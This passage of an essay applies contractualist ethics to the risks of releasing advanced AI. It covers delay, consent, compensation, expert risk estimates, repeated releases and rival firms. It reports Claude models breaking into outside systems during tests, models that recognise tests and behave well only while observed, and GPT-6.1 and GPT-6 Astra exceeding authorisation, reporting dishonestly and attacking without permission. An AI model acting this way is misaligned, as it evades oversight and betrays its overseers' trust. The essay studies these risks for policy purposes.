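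The average again combines very different figures. In the next table, a year's delay is assumed to cut the risk from 5 to 4 per cent, and success is assumed to bring 1,400 years. The table leaves out the year of waiting, which hardly affects the totals.

| Person | Chance of dying during the year | Expected years if released now | Expected years if released a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 22-year-old | 0.07% | 1,330 | 1,343 |
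| Average person | 0.76% | 1,330 | 1,334 |
| Seriously ill person | 10% | 1,330 | 1,210 |

The 22-year-old and the average person do better by waiting, but the ill person loses 120 expected years. She would be worse off even if the delay removed the danger completely. If only the strongest complaints are compared, she could insist on immediate release over the objections of everyone who would be safer waiting, even though the extra percentage point of risk means about 80 million expected deaths. This resembles the case of Donald and the volcano, in which one dying man's claim outweighed a small risk to a whole city.

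There are good reasons to resist this result. The ill person benefits from an early release only if treatments reach her in time, and Bostrom himself observes that many medical innovations must pass through long clinical trials. She is also claiming a rescue that would impose extra danger on other people. Scanlon's discussion of organs is relevant because a person who would gain many years from someone else's kidney is not therefore entitled to it.

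The company may also have the better option of using the system for medical research under tight security while delaying wider release. The ill person would then have little reason to object to the delay, and investors could not use her complaint to justify releasing the rest of the product sooner.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that many people are far more cautious than they would be if they followed Bostrom's arithmetic. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1 per cent risk would shorten the life expectancy of someone who could otherwise expect 60 more years by about seven months. Judged by life expectancy alone,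 these respondents would gain far more than they would lose by accepting the risk.

In the same survey, 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. Whether the delay is good for the average person depends on how much longer she thinks AI would let her live. At today's death rate, if success would give her 1,400 years, she can expect about 1,330 years from an immediate launch and 1,300 from a delayed one. If success would add only 20 years to the 40 she would otherwise have, she can expect about 57 and 58 years respectively. Respondents may have supported the delay because they did not expect to live for centuries.

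Exposed people may also care about things other than the length of their own lives. The mathematician Häggström makes this objection to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not name 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He himself cares about future generations, which Bostrom's paper leaves out. Häggström considers it paternalistic to insist that people are confused and would want an early launch if they thought clearly. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a version that could kill everyone.

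Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others now alive. He thinks it makes little difference overall, because grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake are offset by younger people who want an early launch for their parents' sake. Concern for people not yet born has no such offset and would generally favour waiting, because they would never be born if humanity died out.

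For contractualists, these surveys are useful but not decisive. An unusually nervous person has no stronger complaint than anyone else, but when half of a sample rejects a 1 per cent risk, that is some evidence that people in general have reasons that a life-expectancy calculation misses. The rejections could also reflect distrust of the offer. Noetel reports that only 23 per cent of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

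Someone could think a gamble worth taking and still object that the company did not make it safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model to compare a future of lasting abundance with the same future after a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. In the model, the representative person would give up at least 70 per cent of her consumption every year to remove that risk. She might still accept the risk if the only alternative were to go without the technology for ever. A company that shows people would rather have a dangerous system than none has therefore not yet answered their complaint that it could have made the system safer.

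### Asking for permission

A patient normally decides for herself whether to have risky surgery. Critics have noticed that Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves this out, and Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström's earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025), contrasts AI companies with a taxi driver who approaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family refuses. Unlike the driver, the head of an AI company asks hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives a release might endanger.

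The rules for consent in medicine do not fit projects that affect everybody. If each person had a veto, almost all large projects would be blocked, including most of the technology that has made people richer. But letting projects proceed without everyone's agreement exposes some people to risks they have not agreed to. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks this should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

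Contractualists do not have to give everyone a veto either, because their test is whether people could *reasonably* reject the risk, not whether they actually accept it. The company therefore does not need every exposed person's consent, but it must be able to justify the risk to each of them.

Häggström proposes collective consent instead. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to superintelligence before anyone builds it, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. On present evidence such a majority is unlikely. In an informal survey of Americans described in *my hobby running deranged surveys*, 6 per cent thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75 per cent thought it was a bad one.

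Existing elections are a poor substitute for the vote Häggström wants. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken in late May and early June. Although 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues. A government elected mainly on other issues could not claim its voters had agreed to the risk. American voters also cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Peru, who would die in the same catastrophe.

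Even a proper world vote would leave a difficulty for contractualists, because the size of a majority does not weaken anybody's complaint. If 60 per cent voted for release because they would probably gain from it, the other 40 per cent, who would only bear the danger, could still complain just as strongly. Children would have no vote, although the first table shows that they can have the most to lose.

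A fair vote can nevertheless improve the justification, because it partly answers an exposed person's objection to leaving her safety to a company's discretion. Even if she loses, the vote gives her some influence and a chance to persuade others. A contractualist could therefore require public approval for a risk to everyone without treating approval as sufficient. Investors would have a weak complaint against this requirement, because exempting them would protect their returns by denying everyone else a say.

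### Using an average attitude to risk

Scharding (2020), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that existing contractualist approaches, including the ex ante one, do not respond to differences in people's attitudes to risk, so some people could reasonably reject the limits those approaches set. Two people may agree about the odds and the stakes and still disagree about whether to take the chance. Scharding looks for a limit that takes account of these attitudes without giving each person a veto.

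The proposal draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Such a person might square the probability of the good outcome before multiplying it by the years of life that outcome would give her. If she has 40 years left and success would give her 60 instead, release is worthwhile for her only if (1 − *x*)² × 60 is greater than 40. The highest risk she should accept is then 18 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for someone who simply maximises her life expectancy, and Frick's formula does not account for this difference.

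Scharding would calculate the population's average risk preference and permit only risks below it. This would prevent a company's founders, who may be unusually bold, from using their own attitude as the standard for everyone, and would stop one very anxious person from blocking every project.

But the average can be unfair to cautious people. Suppose half the population would accept no risk of catastrophe in return for AI's possible benefits, and the other half would accept 10 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, so Scharding's rule would allow a risk of 4 per cent, which half the population finds unacceptable. They could raise Scharding's own objection to other contractualists, since the rule does not respond to *their* attitude. A few enthusiasts who would accept almost any risk could also raise the average for everyone else. Using the median would reduce the enthusiasts' influence, but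 would still leave the most cautious people facing more danger than they would accept.

The mathematician Häggström presumably also has something like individual limits in mind when he discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's *Faust parameter*. This is the highest probability of human extinction that the person would accept for AI development to continue. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent, partly because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to give his own figure but says it is far below his estimate of the present risk. He also warns that a limit someone accepts for AI as a whole cannot apply separately to each release, because the risks accumulate.

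The level of risk a typical person would accept is therefore more useful for ruling risks out than for justifying them. A company can hardly expect everyone exposed to accept a risk that even a typical person would refuse. But when a typical person would accept the risk, the company must still justify it to those who have less to gain or more to lose.

### Paying people for the danger

A company might instead promise compensation. Suppose a release gives each exposed person a one-in-100,000 risk of death. At $10 million per life, that is an expected loss of $100 each. If the company paid everyone $100 in advance, nobody would have worse prospects than before by that measure, and even Morgan-Knapp's strict standard would allow the release. Paying eight billion people would cost $800 billion, but a company could afford the payments if the risk or the population were smaller.

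Endörfer thinks that ex ante contractualists go wrong in treating such payments as sufficient. In his example of people living under flight paths, the one-in-a-million injury from debris befalls Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, and costs him his left arm. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully make up for it and compares two schemes:

- The airlines pay $500,000 to each person whom debris injures, and nothing to anybody else.
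- The airlines pay 50 cents in advance to everyone under the flight path, and nothing more to anyone who is injured.

Before the accident, both schemes are worth 50 cents to Jeb, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to reject the advance payment. If the airlines raised it to $1, that person would have a reason to prefer it. Yet it seems callous to tell a man who has just lost his arm that we already compensated him with a dollar. Endörfer calls this the *callousness objection*. Ex post contractualists avoid it because only the large payment removes the injured person's burden.

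An ex ante contractualist could answer that people at risk would fear receiving nothing after an injury, or that most people dislike large uncertain losses. Endörfer replies that the airlines could address both concerns by adding a little to the advance payment, enough to satisfy a person of normal caution, and still owe Jeb nothing afterwards. This would often cost more in total than compensating only the injured, but if many people shared the extra cost, none would have a strong complaint.

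Another answer is that we have a duty to help Jeb once he is injured, whatever we owed him before. Endörfer sees a dilemma. If the duty covers only a bandage and a ride to hospital, the callousness remains. If it requires help worth as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists can also rely on it to permit air travel. Ex ante contractualists would then lose one of the main advantages they claim over ex post contractualists, whose view they say forbids too much.

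The second half of this dilemma seems less damaging than the first. Once Jeb is injured, he is an identified person with a severe need. If 100 million passengers shared the cost of helping him, each would pay half a cent. Frick already requires people to justify each stage of a policy when they carry it out, and nobody could justify refusing Jeb then. Ex post contractualists could say the same, but that would show only that the two views agree about injuries money can repair. They would still disagree about deaths, where the charge of forbidding too much was always most serious.

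Payment also does not make every risk permissible. Endörfer imagines a principle that would let people aim a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at someone's legs, pull the trigger once and pay for any injury. Even full compensation would not make this acceptable, because people have reason to reject being treated this way. Endörfer, quoting the philosopher Peter Railton, warns against turning compensation into "a toll one must pay" for pursuing one's own ends. An AI company that sent everyone $100 and then released its system without asking them would face a similar objection.

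Advance payments would also be cheapest where people are poorest. Someone living on $2 a day might willingly run a risk for $10 that a richer person would not run for $1,000. A company could therefore satisfy the formula at little cost by exposing poor people, whose poverty also makes them favour an early launch in Bostrom's argument. Contractualists who care about how people came to be so poor may not want to accept such low prices.

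Death is the clearest case of a harm that money cannot repair. If a company pays a victim's family, it compensates them for their own loss, not the victim's. Endörfer thinks that when compensation is impossible, ex post contractualists should forbid a practice that is almost certain to kill someone, unless forbidding it would lead to more deaths or comparable harms. That is why ambulances may break traffic rules in an emergency but not to deliver medicine for a cold.

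In a very large catastrophe, compensation would fail even for the survivors. If an AI system killed a tenth of humanity, at $10 million per life the company would owe $8 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year. A promise to pay would be worth almost nothing to an exposed person, so she should not subtract it from her complaint.

If nobody survived, there would be no victim or relative to receive compensation and no company to pay it. A company that might cause human extinction can therefore only reduce the danger or pay people in advance for bearing it, and Endörfer finds advance payment inadequate for Jeb. The airlines in Jeb's case could promise compensation afterwards, and it is callous of them not to, but the company does not have that option.

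## Estimating the risk: uncertain odds, repeated releases and rival firms

Frick's formula multiplies a harm by its probability, but nobody knows how likely a new AI system is to cause a catastrophe. The company that built it may put the risk at 1 in 10,000, its critics at 1 in 100, and a worried public higher still. An exposed person's complaint is a hundred times stronger on the critics' figure than on the company's.

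Epistemic probability depends on what the evidence supports, so neither the company nor the public gets to choose the figure. But informed disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose the company has studied its critics' arguments and thinks there is one chance in ten that they are right. It should then use neither figure but a weighted average:

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/900

This is about eleven times the company's own estimate, and it can reverse the verdict. If an investor's loss from delay is 0.1 per cent of an exposed person's loss from death, the threshold *L*/*D* is 1 in 1,000. For the risk to stay below that threshold, the company would have to be about 91 per cent sure that its critics are wrong.

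The company also has a conflict of interest, since a low estimate lets it earn money sooner. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before release. Contractualists have a good reason to agree, because the company controls the system and can investigate it far more easily than the people it endangers. Frick excuses ignorance only when learning more would be too burdensome. So before a company relies on its own estimate, it owes exposed people whatever tests it can reasonably run, and then a check by somebody who earns nothing from the release, though it does not have to convince everybody.

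### What 272 experts estimated

One way to look beyond the company is to ask many experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, run in three rounds in late 2025. Experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons and could then change their ratings. For the risks they knew about, they estimated how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

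The experts considered two futures. In one, governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
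| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even with safeguards, they gave every risk at least a 5 per cent chance. We cannot add these chances together because the risks overlap, and nobody estimated the chance that at least one of them would end in catastrophe.

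We also cannot put these figures straight into Frick's formula, which requires the chance that a particular person dies. If a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities killed one million of the world's eight billion people, it would kill one person in 8,000, so a 21.5 per cent chance of it would give each person a risk of death of about 1 in 37,000. If it killed everyone, each person's risk would be 21.5 per cent, and if it only destroyed money, the risk of death would be zero.

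Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but these are for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. The upper figure implies an individual risk of at least 1 in 2,900. Even so, an exposed person could have a stronger complaint on the forecasters' upper figure than on the Delphi panel's estimate, depending on how many people the panel's catastrophe would kill.

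Saeri and colleagues warn that their averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts may also have imagined different safeguards, because they were given only a brief description. Even so, the gap between the two columns is more useful to a contractualist than either column alone. If cost-effective safeguards would cut a risk by ten percentage points, the people exposed have a complaint against omitting those safeguards, whatever they think of the remaining risk. But the figures cover the whole industry, so they do not measure the danger of any one company's next release.

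### METR's reviews of Anthropic

People have to rely mostly on the company for that. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger of *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the previous rating was "very low", and the company also had to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards.

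METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in the training meant to give its models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

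These judgements are consistent. An inspector who does not trust a boiler's safety valve may still be sure that the boiler is too small to destroy the building, but that assurance would not extend to a bigger boiler. METR's agreement applies to the models Anthropic had in July and offers little reassurance about more capable ones. Even for the July models, calling the risk "low" does not settle the comparison with investors, because the threshold ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 depending on the investor's losses.

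The October review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much better access when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

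Exposed people might accept that reason, since faster progress elsewhere could endanger them too, but it also suits a company with competitors. The secrecy is easier to justify because METR saw the evidence and could tell the public whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. In a companion review of the risks from automated research, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

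Even with better access, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, talk of auditing companies' safety claims is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Without such methods, a company that gives a precise figure for the risk is claiming more than anyone knows, and it should show outsiders how much of the figure is judgement.

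### A danger that is fixed but unknown

A company can also be wrong about what has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search found three of the incidents. The company found the fourth, which took place in January, only after it noticed in August that the search had missed some of the records it was assembling to share with METR.

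A finished model may likewise have a dangerous disposition that nobody has found. Suppose that, on the evidence, there is a 1 per cent chance that a model will kill everyone once the company releases it and a 99 per cent chance that it is harmless, and that training has already settled which it is. If we discount by evidential probability, as Frick does, each exposed person's complaint has 1 per cent of its full strength. If we discount by objective probability, as Steuwer does, the complaint has either its full strength or none, depending on whether the model is in fact dangerous, which nobody knows.

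In many cases the two measures agree. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* accepts the standard principle that someone who knows the objective chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen. For a model that fails at random one time in a thousand, both measures give one in a thousand, but they differ when the facts are already settled and unknown.

Taken literally, the objective measure gives strange results. A company that skipped its safety tests and got lucky would have exposed nobody to any danger, while a careful company whose tests missed a deadly disposition would have faced eight billion full-strength complaints. The measure also gives no usable advice, because neither company can know for certain whether its product has such a disposition. A natural remedy is to weight the two possibilities by the evidence for each. This gives 1 per cent × full strength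 + 99 per cent × nothing, which is Frick's answer. A contractualist could instead say that a possible full-strength complaint blocks release, but this would bring back gridlock, because almost any new product might have a fatal hidden flaw.

The choice of probability therefore matters less for a single all-or-nothing danger than it first seems. It would matter if a company sold 100 different models to 100 towns knowing that exactly one was deadly, but not which one, because somebody would then already be doomed in Steuwer's sense.

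Tests might find a fixed danger, which gives it one practical advantage over a random one. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of being deadly, and a test catches nine in ten deadly models and never fails a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if deadly models can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, the test might catch only one in ten, and a pass would lower the chance only to 0.9 per cent.

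Häggström thinks this makes present safety testing largely circular, because the results can be trusted only if the model is not deceiving its testers, which is part of what the testers want to find out. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A company should therefore give a clean result little weight until it has independent reason to think the test would have caught the problem.

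### Thirty-five releases

Even a good estimate of the risk from one release can mislead if there will be many. Häggström expects that if every company accepted, for each new model, the 2 per cent risk of extinction that Aaronson would accept for AI as a whole, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases.

If each release carries a risk *p*, and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe after *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2 per cent, the chance is 49.7 per cent after 34 releases and 50.7 per cent after 35. The next table shows how quickly smaller risks accumulate.

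| Risk per release | Chance of catastrophe after 35 releases | Releases needed to pass one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 35 |
| 1% | 30% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.35% | 6,932 |

To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2 per cent, developers would have to hold each one to about 1 in 1,700.

Treating the risk of each release as independent is a large assumption. If all the models came from one training method, and the only question was whether that method produces deadly models, the chance of catastrophe after 35 releases would still be 2 per cent, because the first harmless release would show that the method was safe. In reality, a harmless release is some evidence that the next one will be harmless, but that evidence is weaker the more capable the next model is. METR called the risk low mainly because of the limits of current models, and that reason will not hold for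 many more upgrades.

Whether adding up the risk across releases favours the public depends on who profits. If one investor would profit from every release, the returns she would lose by waiting accumulate at nearly the same rate as the danger, so *L*/*D* hardly changes. If each release enriches different investors, an exposed person bears the risk of all 35, while each investor can complain only about the one that would have paid her. Comparing complaints one release at a time leaves out this difference.

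### Judging each stage when it comes

Frick judges policies that unfold over time by what he calls the *decomposition test*. We break the policy into the separate acts that carry it out. For each act, we ask whether the agent, when performing it, could justify it to every person affected, given what the agent would know by then. If any act fails, the policy fails, even if it gave everyone better prospects at the start. Frick uses this test to rule out the lottery for lethal medical experiments.

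For an AI company, the stages might be training a model, using it internally, releasing it and keeping it on sale. Suppose a company adopts a release schedule that is a good gamble for everybody, and then tests show that one model is unusually dangerous. The company cannot defend releasing that model by saying the schedule was sensible when adopted.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it would not. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and one of whether it honestly reported what it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1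 looks like a good call*, notes that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

The test results raised the estimate of catastrophic risk that an ex ante contractualist should use for GPT-6.1 Astra, though they did not show that the model would cause a catastrophe. An investor who had counted on the October launch could not reasonably insist on the earlier, lower estimate.

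The same reasoning applies to models already on sale. Jackson also describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets that it had described as real. A company keeps a model available every day, so under the decomposition test OpenAI needed to justify doing so in light of this evidence, as well as considering the evidence when judging its next product.

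A policy may improve everyone's prospects only because it commits the agent to a later act that someone could then reject. The decomposition test rules out such a policy even though the ex ante Pareto principle supports it, so Frick cannot hold the principle without exceptions. The test also does not limit the risk that accumulates across releases. Each of the 35 releases might be justifiable on the day it happened, so every stage would pass even as the total risk rose above one half.

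In an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, the philosopher Kerah Gordon-Solmon discusses contractualism's difficulty with risk. According to a short Queen's University notice about the article, contractualism resolves some moral conflicts well but does less well when substantial risks and benefits are involved, and Gordon-Solmon looks for a solution in the core thoughts behind the theory. One of those thoughts is that people justify acts by the principles that permit them. For repeated releases, this suggests that the company must be able to justify both today's release on today's evidence and a principle that permits every release like it. Both requirements are needed because the first guards against a model that turns out worse than expected and the second guards against a long series of small risks.

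### If a rival would release anyway

A company may accept all this but reply that its own release adds little or nothing to anyone's risk, because a competitor will release something just as dangerous if the company holds back.

Frick's formula seems to support the company, because a person's complaint depends on what else the company could do. Suppose a rival will release a system with a 3 per cent chance of killing everyone unless the company captures the market first with a system that has only a 1 per cent chance. Holding back would raise each exposed person's risk by two percentage points, so on those figures she has no complaint against the release and should welcome it.

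Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's strategy in a similar way in a reply that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He calls it a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and he thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

The defence relies on a prediction about rivals, and the company has an interest in making that prediction pessimistic. The evidence is mixed. Jackson thinks Anthropic might want to take advantage of OpenAI's delay, and that companies further behind have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns. But Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. A company's own release may also make its rivals hurry, in which case it cannot treat their conduct as outside its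 influence.

Even when the prediction is correct, letting every company rely on it gives the wrong result. Suppose five companies have built systems with the same hidden flaw. If any of them releases, there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies, and later releases add no further risk. Each company can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference, because the other four will release anyway. If we judge the companies one by one, a person facing a 1 per cent risk of death has no complaint against any of them.

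She does have a complaint against the principle the companies all rely on, which is that a company may release a dangerous system if others would do so anyway. She faces a 1 per cent risk if companies generally follow that principle, and none if no company may release such a system. Her complaint is therefore based on the full 1 per cent, and she can compare it in the usual way with an investor's complaint against a principle forbidding release. The companies' excuse no longer applies under that stricter principle, because each could say that others would release a system anyway only while the others were relying on the same excuse.

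The investors might reject the permissive principle too. Suppose the five systems instead carry independent risks of 1 in 4,000 each, and that each company's release would give its own investors a benefit worth 0.1 per cent of a life. An investor who owns shares in only one of the companies and has an average life expectancy would then face the following prospects:

- If only her company releases, she gains 0.1 per cent and risks 0.025 per cent.
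- If all five release, she still gains 0.1 per cent but risks about 0.125 per cent.
- If none releases, she gains and risks nothing.

Whatever the other four do, she does better if her company releases, because the profit is worth more to her than the added danger. But she would be better off if all five held back than if all five released, and so would people who own no shares. If those are the only two options, the ex ante Pareto principle favours a general halt, although it would not favour a halt by her company alone. Saeri and colleagues likewise describe the industry's situation as a collective-action problem, in which a cautious developer bears the burden of its caution while everyone benefits.

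None of this shows that one company must stop while the others continue. If its rivals will not comply, stopping might cost its investors a great deal and protect nobody. But a principle for this situation can require the company to do more than predict that its rivals will continue. By Scanlon's reasoning about missing norms, a company that cites its rivals would have to support a limit that binds all of them, including itself, and be ready to stop when they do. It would also have to let outsiders check its claim to be safer, since the comparison between 1 and 3 per cent otherwise rests only on the company's word.

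Anthropic's record by this standard is uneven. Replying to the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei cites sacrifices such as supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz lists Calvin's complaints, including that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin also objects that Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Dropping the commitment at least fits the argument about rivals, because a company that stops alone may achieve nothing. The draft bill is much harder to reconcile with that argument, because a government that can block every company's releases would free each of them from having to race.

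Governments can also stop the rival, which no single company can do. The company may be able to justify the release that lowers an exposed person's risk from 3 to 1 per cent. She still has a complaint about the remaining 1 per cent, but it is against a government that allowed one release when it could have prevented both.
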